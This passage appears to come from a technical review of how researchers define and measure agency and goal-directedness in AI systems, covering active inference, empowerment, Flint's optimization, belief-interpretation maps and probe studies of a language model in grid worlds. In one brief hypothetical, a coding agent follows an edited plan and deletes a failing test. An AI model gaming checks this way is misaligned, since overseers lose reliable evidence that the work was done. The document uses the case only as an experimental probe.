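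Now make the shock mild, with a utility of −0.4. An arm is then worth 0.8 on average, and the one-step agent gambles. An agent that looks two steps ahead, and can plan to go wherever the cue points, does better:

| Steps ahead | Shock | G, arm first | G, cue first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.69 | Cue |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.80 | −0.69 | Arm |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2.69 | Cue |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.60 | −2.69 | Cue |

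Checking the cue first isn't always the right choice, even for the deeper planner. If the cue is correct only 75% of the time, its information is worth 0.13 instead of 0.69. With the mild shock, checking first then scores −1.53, slightly worse than the −1.60 for going straight to an arm (lower is better).

The two-step agent would choose the cue in both rows of the table even without the bonus for information, because it foresees the cheese, but the one-step agent needs the bonus. Wilson and colleagues limit their agent to one step to show that it seeks information for its own sake. This makes the simulation a poor illustration of temporal depth, since the agent has as little depth as a planner can have. The agent would seek a cue just as strongly if it revealed something useless, such as which of two songs will play later, as long as its model included the songs. Wilson and colleagues suggest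 fixing this by counting only information about observations the agent has preferences over.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the hidden states. Wilson and colleagues define them so that entering an arm yields no information. If the hidden state were the cheese's location, finding cheese or a shock in the right arm would reveal it as surely as the cue does. With the strong shock, the one-step agent would then score both choices at −0.69 and have no reason to check the cue.

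### Beliefs, desires and explanations

Wilson and colleagues think the usual definitions of AI agency, based on autonomy and goal-directedness, leave out too much. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they propose three criteria for agency. Intentionality means the system bases its actions on its own beliefs, desires or plans. Rationality means its decisions follow from its understanding of the world. Explainability means an observer can trace the system's actions causally to those beliefs, desires and understanding.

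They express all three in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice when an agent can't see everything that matters. One table gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and another gives the probability of moving between states after each action. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it currently assigns to the hidden states, and its desires are its preferences over observations. It updates its beliefs, calculates G for each plan, chooses one and acts. Anyone can inspect these steps in the program to see why the agent acted as it did.

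This scheme guarantees that the agent is rational, so Wilson and colleagues attribute any strange behaviour to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a mistaken model, never to the way the agent decides. That is reasonable for an agent they built, but a system must be able to fail a test for agency, and almost any behaviour would pass if preferences could be chosen freely.

### Counting the options

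To measure how much agency the simulated agent has, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; O) over all ways of choosing the action A, where I(A; O) is the information, in bits, that A carries about the next observation O. If every action leads to a different observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

At the start the agent has three actions, but the two arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock. It therefore has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. Once it is in an arm, all its actions lead to the same observation, so its empowerment is 0. After visiting the cue, it can choose cheese, a shock or another look at the cue, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three situations intermediate, low and high agency, and conclude that seeking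 information increases empowerment.

They acknowledge some limits. They used potential empowerment, which ignores the agent's preferences. An agent that always goes for the cheese would only ever take one course of action, so its actual empowerment is always 0. They also had to design their own maze. In a common software version, the agent observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, which makes 24 possible combinations. Different actions lead to different combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and checking the cue can't raise it.

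A more basic problem is that the same agent, with the same preferences, gets all three scores, because empowerment measures the agent's situation. An agent eating cheese in the right arm has what it wanted but scores 0. The score can also be high when the agent is in a bad situation. Suppose someone installs eight light switches in the arm with the shock, and the agent can set them all in one move. An agent being shocked there would then have 2⁸ = 256 distinguishable options, or 8 bits.

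*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this point. The formula for empowerment contains no goal, and an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may give them broad control over things they don't care about instead of a way to get what they want. In simulations, empowerment was correlated with a measure of how well people could attain their goals, but the two measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

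Empowerment may be more useful as a measure of ability. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated a version of it from records of what language-model agents observed and did in text games, on websites and with software tools. The estimates correlated strongly with the agents' average performance, although the calculation did not use the tasks' goals. They could help researchers judge whether an agent that fails lacks the ability, but not what the agent was trying to do.

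Wilson and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about governance. They argue that only physical constraints work on agents with zero empowerment, that direct controls and changes to preferences work on intermediate ones, and that highly empowered agents need social or normative influence that engages their model of the world. But their maze agent would move from the middle category to the top or the bottom in a single step. They also write that generative AI systems lacked a genuine world model, that future systems with full agency may set their own goals, and that present governance strategies will fall short. They did not test any existing AI agent, and they set the simulated agent's beliefs by hand.

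### Finding the model

Nobody has written down a trained network's beliefs and preferences, so researchers have to find them. Success in the maze wouldn't prove that the network has any, because it could succeed by memorizing three rules: go to the cue, go left if it indicates left, and go right if it indicates right. A network that followed these rules would act exactly like a planner.

The psychologist Edward Tolman ran a better test on rats in 1948. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he showed that rats that had learnt a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which they could not have done from a memorized list of turns. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a comparable model of the world. Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that models that generate text one piece at a time lack one in principle.

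*General agents contain world models* (2025) counts against that view. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks must have learnt an accurate predictive model of its environment. One can extract this model from the agent's policy because choices can reveal expectations. For example, if an agent can win the same prize by betting on the cue or on a fair coin, and it reliably bets on the cue, it is in effect treating the cue as more than 50% reliable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that are partly hidden and partly random.

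This also casts doubt on the claim in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* that model-free reinforcement learning produces merely reactive behaviour. Model-free methods train a policy without building an explicit model, but the trained policy may still contain an implicit one.

Researchers can use the extraction method only if they know the agent's goals. A planner uses a model and a goal to work out a policy. Researchers can infer a goal from a policy and a model, or a model from a policy and a goal, but with a trained network they may have only the policy. They could give the agent goals, extract its model, and then use the model to infer what it pursues when its instructions leave it a choice. That works only if the agent adopted the goals it was given, which may itself be in doubt.

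*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view any action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, but the network may not plan with that model. A causal test would be more convincing. Researchers could look for activations that represent the cue as reliable and change them to represent it as random. A planner should then stop going to the cue first, since checking it would be pointless, while a network following the three rules has no such representation to change. Researchers have found some evidence of planning inside networks.

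### A plan in words

When a language model writes out a plan, the text is evidence of planning only if it affects what the model does next.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this with exam-style questions that models had answered correctly. They put an error into one step of the written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The language model Gemma-2-9B-IT then gave a wrong final answer to 3.9% of school mathematics questions, 22.3% of general knowledge questions and 40.9% of harder reasoning questions. It mostly ignored the error on the easy questions. The rate rose to 64.5% when they put numerical errors into multistep arithmetic instead of school mathematics, so the difficulty of the task mattered more than the type of error. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses cases in which a model settles on its answer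 before writing any reasoning.

Jia and Mu studied exam answers, not plans of action, in models with at most 9 billion parameters, but their method would also work on an agent. Suppose a language model fixing a bug writes that it will repair the program and rerun the tests, and a researcher changes this to say that it will delete the failing test. If the model then deletes the test, the written plan guides its actions. The planning is done by the running agent, including its text, and not by the network alone. But if the model follows whatever plan it finds, that is little evidence that it has a goal of its own.

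If the model repairs the program anyway, the written plan did not determine its behavior. Yet the model has returned to the same end after someone interfered, which is better evidence of a goal than following the plan would have been. A written plan is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal, although changing one is a useful experiment.

### Is the physics still needed?

Millidge and colleagues show that a system's need to keep its free energy low in the future doesn't imply that it must minimize expected free energy, though defenders often present it that way. They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, and get a quantity equal to G plus the expected information gain, which cancels G's bonus for information. Using this quantity in the maze with the strong shock, the one-step agent would score both the arm and the cue at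 0 and have no reason to check. They argue that this quantity discourages exploration, and that the usual formula encourages it only because someone has subtracted the information gain.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that minimizing an ordinary variational free energy recovers G if the agent's model includes suitable extra priors, some for its preferences and some that favour information. This answers the mathematical complaint, but the agent now seeks information because the priors were chosen to make it do so. Kenny's *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) uses neither the free energy principle nor expected free energy. Its agent perceives and plans by minimizing a single measure of the gap between its predictions and its model, using standard machine learning methods.

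Some of the principle's supporters concede much of this. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to least action, which does not explain how to throw a ball. Experiments can refute only a specific model of a specific system. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that producing agentic behaviour requires specifying a model of the agent's exchange with the world, or having a procedure learn it. The physics may still suggest good models to try, but it does not show that a given network contains one.

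Planning also allows a system to have a goal it keeps missing, which the physical theory would class as something the system avoids. In the maze, the designer specifies that the agent prefers cheese. If someone makes the cue random, the agent will get a shock half the time but still prefer cheese as much as before. The planning version can describe this failure because it doesn't infer preferences from where the agent ends up. In a trained network, researchers would have to find the preferences as well as the model.

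## A ball in a valley and a simple machine: formal definitions of optimizing and of having goals

In the maze, the designer had written down what the agent believed and preferred. For other systems, researchers need a definition they can check against behaviour or internal workings. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of states to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so even if disturbed on the way.

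Flint acknowledges that this is very close to having an attractor. The system must include everything involved, so for a house under construction it means the builders, their food, the materials and the site. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Flint works through many other cases:

| System | Optimizing? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
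| The same ball, with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier |
| Tree | Yes | It grows to full size even after losing branches, and can regrow from a stump |
| Satellite in orbit | No | A push puts it into a new orbit, and it does not return to the old one |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Shifting one ball changes where they all come to rest |
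| Capped bottle of water | No | The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the starting set |
| The whole universe | No, or extremely weakly | Almost every possible state is already close to maximum disorder |

(Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a looping attractor. That seems to be a slip, because such an attractor would draw the satellite back after a push.) A rock on a beach fails for the same reason as the bottle. The definition therefore excludes a block of granite, which the broad reading of the free energy principle includes.

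### Ten bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization in bits is log₂ (1/share). *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes, where the share is 2/8 and the optimization is 2 bits.

The same formula can compare the size of Flint's target with the size of the starting set. Suppose a program looks for the minimum of x² by gradient descent, moving a little way downhill at each step:

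new x = x − 0.1 × 2x = 0.8x

The program brings x within 0.01 of zero in at most 31 steps from any starting value between −10 and 10. If someone overwrites x with 7 along the way, the program needs another 30 steps. The target is 0.02 wide and the range is 20 wide, so the target is a thousandth of the range, which corresponds to about 10 bits.

The score depends heavily on the range of starting values. If x starts between −1 and 1, the same program scores only 6.6 bits. A ball that rolls along a curved track 20 centimetres long and settles within a tenth of a millimetre of the lowest point also scores 10 bits, so the measure can't distinguish the ball from the program. The measure also requires knowing the goal. An agent that tries hard and gets the second-worst of eight outcomes scores 0.19 bits, but the same outcome would score 2 bits if the agent's preferences were reversed.

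Yudkowsky thought it useful to talk about a system's goals when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take to get there. He did not think a high score was enough. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. By his standard the ball has no goal, because we can use mechanics to predict its every step. But a better-informed observer might be able to predict every step a person takes too, so Yudkowsky's condition depends partly on the observer.

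### Attractors and agents

Flint's definition seems too broad because it includes every attractor with a wide enough basin, even a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. The research group Dovetail accepts that these count as optimizers. Its page *Defining optimization* says that "attractors represent optimizers" and that agents are the more interesting class. Another Dovetail page, *Optimization*, says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about the change. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain what trying is, which is the question we started with.

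Flint suggests that one difference is how easily a system can be given a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley, but no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else. Yet changing x² to (x − 3)² in the gradient-descent program makes it head for 3 instead of 0, and few people would call the program an agent.

A more promising difference is how much disturbance the system can overcome. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it cools the room whenever the room gets too cold. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would need a model of what its actions do. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for simple decisions. If an agent knows which change someone has made, and chooses nearly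 as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes, then we can infer an approximately correct model of cause and effect from its choices. This helps define Dovetail's special class, although the theorem covers only agents that perform very well.

### Training, the network and the running agent

Training fits Flint's definition fairly well. The weights can start almost anywhere, and training moves them towards the much smaller set with low error. If someone scrambles a few weights partway through, later steps will usually repair the damage. Much less is known about where else a run could end up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it as an open question which attractors training has and how disturbances steer a run towards or away from them.

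The target of training is not the same thing as the goal of the trained network. In CoinRun, the target set included both agents that sought the coin and agents that ran to the right.

A trained network producing a single answer is not an optimizing system. Flint's example is a network that identifies faces in one pass through its layers. If someone overwrites an activation during the pass, the network has no general tendency to return to the right answer. The same is true of a language model calculating one token.

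By contrast, if a language model running as an agent fixes a bug and someone undoes the repair, the tests fail again and the model makes another repair. The model, its tools and the files together therefore tend towards a state in which the tests pass. With random weights, the model would write gibberish and the program would stay broken. Flint's definition can thus separate a trained model from an untrained one, which closure of constraints and the free energy principle could not do. It also covers goals with no end point, such as moving right, because Flint counts a person who always wants more money as part of an optimizing system.

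Flint refuses to say which part of a system does the optimizing. The researcher Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replies that the question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The same may be true of whether a goal belongs to a network or to the Assistant character, but developers who want to change the goal still need to know what to alter.

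Flint's definition allows for some failures, since a large enough disturbance can knock a system out of its basin. But if a model always tries to repair programs and never succeeds, its states do not tend towards a working program, so we cannot identify its goal using this definition.

### A machine that follows a light

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent by what its internal states could mean. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of model Wilson and colleagues used for the maze.) Biehl and Virgo consider a machine whose internal state determines its output. Each input moves the machine to a new state, perhaps with some randomness.

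An observer then imagines a world with hidden states, a rule for how that world changes and produces inputs, and a reward. The observer also chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each machine state m a belief ψ(m), meaning a probability for each hidden state. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, had introduced such maps for systems that form beliefs but do not act. The interpretation is valid if it meets two conditions:

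1. When an input takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that Bayes's rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking account of the output and the input.
2. The output in state m is the best action for the belief ψ(m), given the reward.

A simple machine has two states, L and R. A light flashing on the left puts it in L, and a light flashing on the right puts it in R, whatever state it was in before. In L it opens the left box, and in R it opens the right box.

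For the imagined world, suppose that someone tosses a fair coin before each flash to decide which box to put cheese in. The light flashes on the correct side 80% of the time, and finding the cheese earns a reward of 1. Let L mean "80% likely to be on the left" and R mean "80% likely to be on the right". Because of the coin toss, the probability of each side is 50% before a flash. After a left flash, Bayes's rule gives the left box a probability of

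(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This matches the belief assigned to L. The calculation for a right flash is the same with the sides swapped, so the first condition holds. In L, opening the left box earns 0.8 on average and opening the right box earns 0.2, so the machine opens the better one and the second condition holds too. The machine therefore counts as an agent that wants cheese and has a roughly reliable light to guide it.

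Now suppose that the cheese stays in the same box throughout. A second left flash should raise the probability of the left box to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

But the machine is still in L, which stands for 80%, so this interpretation fails. To keep track of the evidence, a machine would need a separate state for every possible difference between the number of left flashes and the number of right flashes. Virgo and colleagues describe such a machine, which has infinitely many states.

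Biehl and Virgo use a harder example, a decision problem whose solution the mathematician Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states. Its output switches when this number reaches about 0.12.

### What looking inside adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so improves our predictions of it. Some measures of goal-directedness in trained networks also rely on prediction. Biehl and Virgo instead ask whether a system's internal changes fit the beliefs and goals we assign to it. After two left flashes, the two-state machine and a machine that counts flashes both open the left box, so we can't yet tell them apart by their behaviour. We can tell them apart by their internal states, because the second flash changed only the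 counting machine's state.

The definition also allows a system to have false beliefs about the world and a goal it never reaches. In the free energy principle, a system's beliefs come from the actual statistics of its surroundings, whereas Biehl and Virgo's imagined world need not match the real one, which need not have a steady state. In a room where the light is always wrong, the two-state machine will never find any cheese. It still counts as wanting cheese and having a false belief about the light, since neither condition depends on the real room.

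The same freedom makes the goal ambiguous. Suppose the observer imagines that the light is wrong 80% of the time and that the reward is for opening the empty box. L now means that the cheese is probably on the right, so opening the left box is the best choice. Both conditions hold again. The machine could be seeking cheese and trusting the light, or avoiding cheese and distrusting it. Moving the cheese can't show which interpretation is correct, because the machine responds only to the light. Levine notes that, in general, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether facts outside the system, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could identify the correct one. But the CoinRun experiments showed that a designer's intention can be a poor guide to what a network pursues.

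Some valid interpretations are trivial. With a constant reward, every action is optimal, as with the thrown ball. The observer can also satisfy the first condition by imagining a hidden world that copies the machine's internal states. Any machine without randomness then counts as an agent, including a pocket calculator. Even under the sensible interpretation, the two-state machine doesn't plan; it follows the rule "open the box on the side that flashed". The definition therefore can't distinguish a network that plans its way through the T-shaped maze from one that has memorized three rules.

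It is also fragile. Suppose that once in a billion flashes, a fault sends the two-state machine to the wrong state. Either state is now possible after a left flash, and every possible next state must carry the correct belief, so L and R must both mean "80% left". After a right flash, they must both mean "80% right". These requirements conflict unless both states carry one unchanging belief, which would give the machine no reason to open different boxes. Virgo and colleagues found that, in general, a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. The rare fault therefore rules out the sensible interpretation of an almost perfect cheese-finder, even though a flawless calculator keeps its empty one.

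### Relaxing the conditions

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) relax the demand for optimal choice. They allow a system to count if no system with the same limits, such as having no memory, could do better. For example, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. But McGregor et al. show that in a problem of this kind, no beliefs one assigns to the driver will update properly.

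They also find that a system's goal can affect which beliefs it makes sense to assign to the system. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and its first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but it can't see the result. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt succeeded, but only action B can bring success if the first attempt failed. A second success is worth nothing, so the agent should choose B. An observer could then say that the agent believes the first attempt failed, although the evidence suggests it succeeded.

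McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, so they do not solve the problem of empty interpretations. One can always say that a deterministic system believes any move other than the one it makes would ruin its chances forever. They doubt that such a belief would often explain anything, but they do not yet have a method for ranking interpretations. They suspect that one will come from the limits on what a system can compute.

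Other work has replaced probabilities with sets of possibilities. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) used this approach to connect interpretation maps with a principle in control theory, roughly that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. That result required a controller that could observe everything relevant. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement, replaced the best possible reward with a "good set" of states that the system must stay within, and let the system forget information.

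A thermostat shows why forgetting helps. Suppose the good set is 19 to 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one with it off, and the thermostat switches the heater on at 20 and off at 24. Once this cycle is running, "on" can mean that the room is somewhere from 20 to 23, and "off" that it is from 21 to 24. When the sensor reads 22, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 22. The thermostat can store only "on" or "off", so it keeps the vaguer belief, which is still true and is enough to keep the room within the good set.

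Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever a system can stay within its good set, an observer can assign it beliefs of this kind. The observer can therefore assign beliefs even to a doorstop, though the only one is that things are fine and will remain so. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and suggest that the important difference is how closely changes in a system are tied to changes in its surroundings, though they have not yet turned this into a measure. The theorem applies only to systems without randomness, and they say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward.

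### Looking for beliefs in a network

Nobody has a method for finding these interpretations in a large network. Biehl and Virgo specify only the input to a search and what it would look for. Even if each node had just two levels, a network of 1,000 nodes would have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and an interpretation would have to assign a belief to each one. McGregor and colleagues think that inferring goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone would probably also take too much computation.

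Researchers have made more progress on beliefs in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They train a transformer on sequences from a process with known hidden states, so they can calculate the correct belief at every point and look for it in the activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations in the final layer matched the pattern of correct beliefs, but activations partway through the network did not. An interpretation map might therefore fit one part of a network and fail in another.

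*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two processes that respond to each other, as an agent and its surroundings do. A linear formula applied to the transformer's final activations recovered the beliefs about each process, accounting for at least 99.2% of the variation. This tests a candidate map on a real network and does not require an exact match. But the researchers knew which beliefs to look for because they had built the processes, and nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text. The transformer also only predicted the next symbol, so even a perfect map of its beliefs would not show what it would do if it could choose between actions.

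## A language model in a grid world: measuring goal-directedness in trained networks

Nobody can yet search a large network for a complete set of beliefs and goals, so researchers usually test one by asking how well they can predict its behavior if they assume it has a goal. This approach comes from Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we expect it to do what it was built for, as we expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a good chess computer can't follow its circuits or its program, but can expect it to find a strong move. Dennett thought that any system we can predict well in this way really has beliefs and desires.

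### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare explaining a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with explaining it as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. Newton's laws are the simpler explanation of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 °C" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. The device description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short and predicts a lot.

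Their experiment used a triangle that moved around a board with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could detect only what was directly in front of it and its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

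Each probability on the right is an average over all the devices, or all the goals, that Orseau and colleagues allowed. An explanation therefore does badly if it needs many separate rules to fit the path.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as probable for a device as for an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The method can also recognise a goal in a system that pursues it badly. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet its path was still nearly 100,000 times as probable for an agent. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so simple rules were unlikely to lead there even by a clumsy route.

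The result depends on which explanations the calculation includes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation initially favoured a device over an agent by a factor of about a trillion. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals along the way, it favoured an agent by a factor of about 700 trillion.

Orseau and colleagues also consider devices written in a general programming language. A program can include instructions for pursuing goals, so any agent can be rewritten as a device whose description is longer by only a fixed amount. The evidence for an agent therefore can't exceed a fixed limit, however long one watches. They suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

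### A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

MacDermott and colleagues also begin with Dennett, but they compare a goal with chance rather than with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Give it a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. To avoid assuming that anything with a goal must be perfect at reaching it, they consider every level of success and take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice d in situation s, these policies have the form

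π(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably. The score is

average of ln π(d | s) − ln (1/n)

for whichever β predicts best, with n the number of options. For this mouse the best β is ln 2, which makes the formula predict a turn towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.500. For a coin toss it is −ln 2 = −0.693. The mouse's score is therefore ln 2 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.693, and one that chose at random would score 0.

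We can read the score as evidence per choice. If the mouse makes 50 choices and 40 are towards the cheese, that record is about 15,000 times (e^(50 × 0.193)) as probable under the formula as under coin tosses. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.193, with a negative β, because it is just as predictable. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

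When the goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a board of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. With the true reward as the utility function, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy. Searching over utility functions instead gave 34.3 for one square and 35.4 for four. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its behaviour better.

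The score depends heavily on what the utility function may refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, just as every policy is optimal under a reward for following it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. For a model fixing a bug, the utility function could refer to the state of the program instead. But if the tests pass exactly when the program works, the goals "repair the program" and "make the tests pass" get the same score. The measure covers only the conditions under which the data were collected, so it would not have predicted goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. MacDermott and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the conditions to see which utility function still predicts the agent's behaviour.

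### A language model on a board

Arghal and colleagues made such changes and also looked inside the network. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a board and asked it for one move at a time towards the goal square. The 300 boards ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with only one route between any two points. The model tried each board ten times.

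On the smallest boards, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then reflected each board, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. If the model had only learned a habit of moving right, like the agent in CoinRun, its performance would have dropped.

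They also added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. Other boards had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same boards without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt from games that keys mean progress. If so, something it learnt in training interfered with the goal in its instructions.

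To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict particular information from another network's activations. One probe predicted whether each square was a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. On 11 by 11 boards it was right about 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations. The probe often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest boards. It located walls less reliably.

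Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map of the grid. If a person walks the wrong way because their map is wrong, the mistake isn't evidence that they don't want to reach their destination.

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real board | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
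| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | (no mistakes) |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but the share is highest on fairly open boards, where two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistake can easily count as correct on a slightly wrong map. The real board also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blurring. When they accepted several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real board did, but accepting more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

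Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. With activations recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, against 41.5% with activations recorded before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. For the first five moves together, the probe did better with the activations from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to sharpen the model's representation of its next move while weakening its representation of the longer plan. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%.

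A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves. They ran the model on a second board with the agent or the goal in a different place, then copied activations from that run into the first. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it when they copied the activations at the text of the board or just before the answer. But copying every layer at the text of the board is close to showing the model the other board, so this doesn't establish that the model uses the map the probe found to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread over many layers, and they leave open whether it affects the moves.

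### Ability and willingness

Decoded maps are one way to tell whether an agent failed because it couldn't do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used another, which needs no access to activations. They split a task into parts, test the model on each part alone, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Goal-directedness is then

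GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair 17.5. Suppose a model measures carefully enough to average 17.3 when measuring is its only task, but its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measurements would allow, which is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

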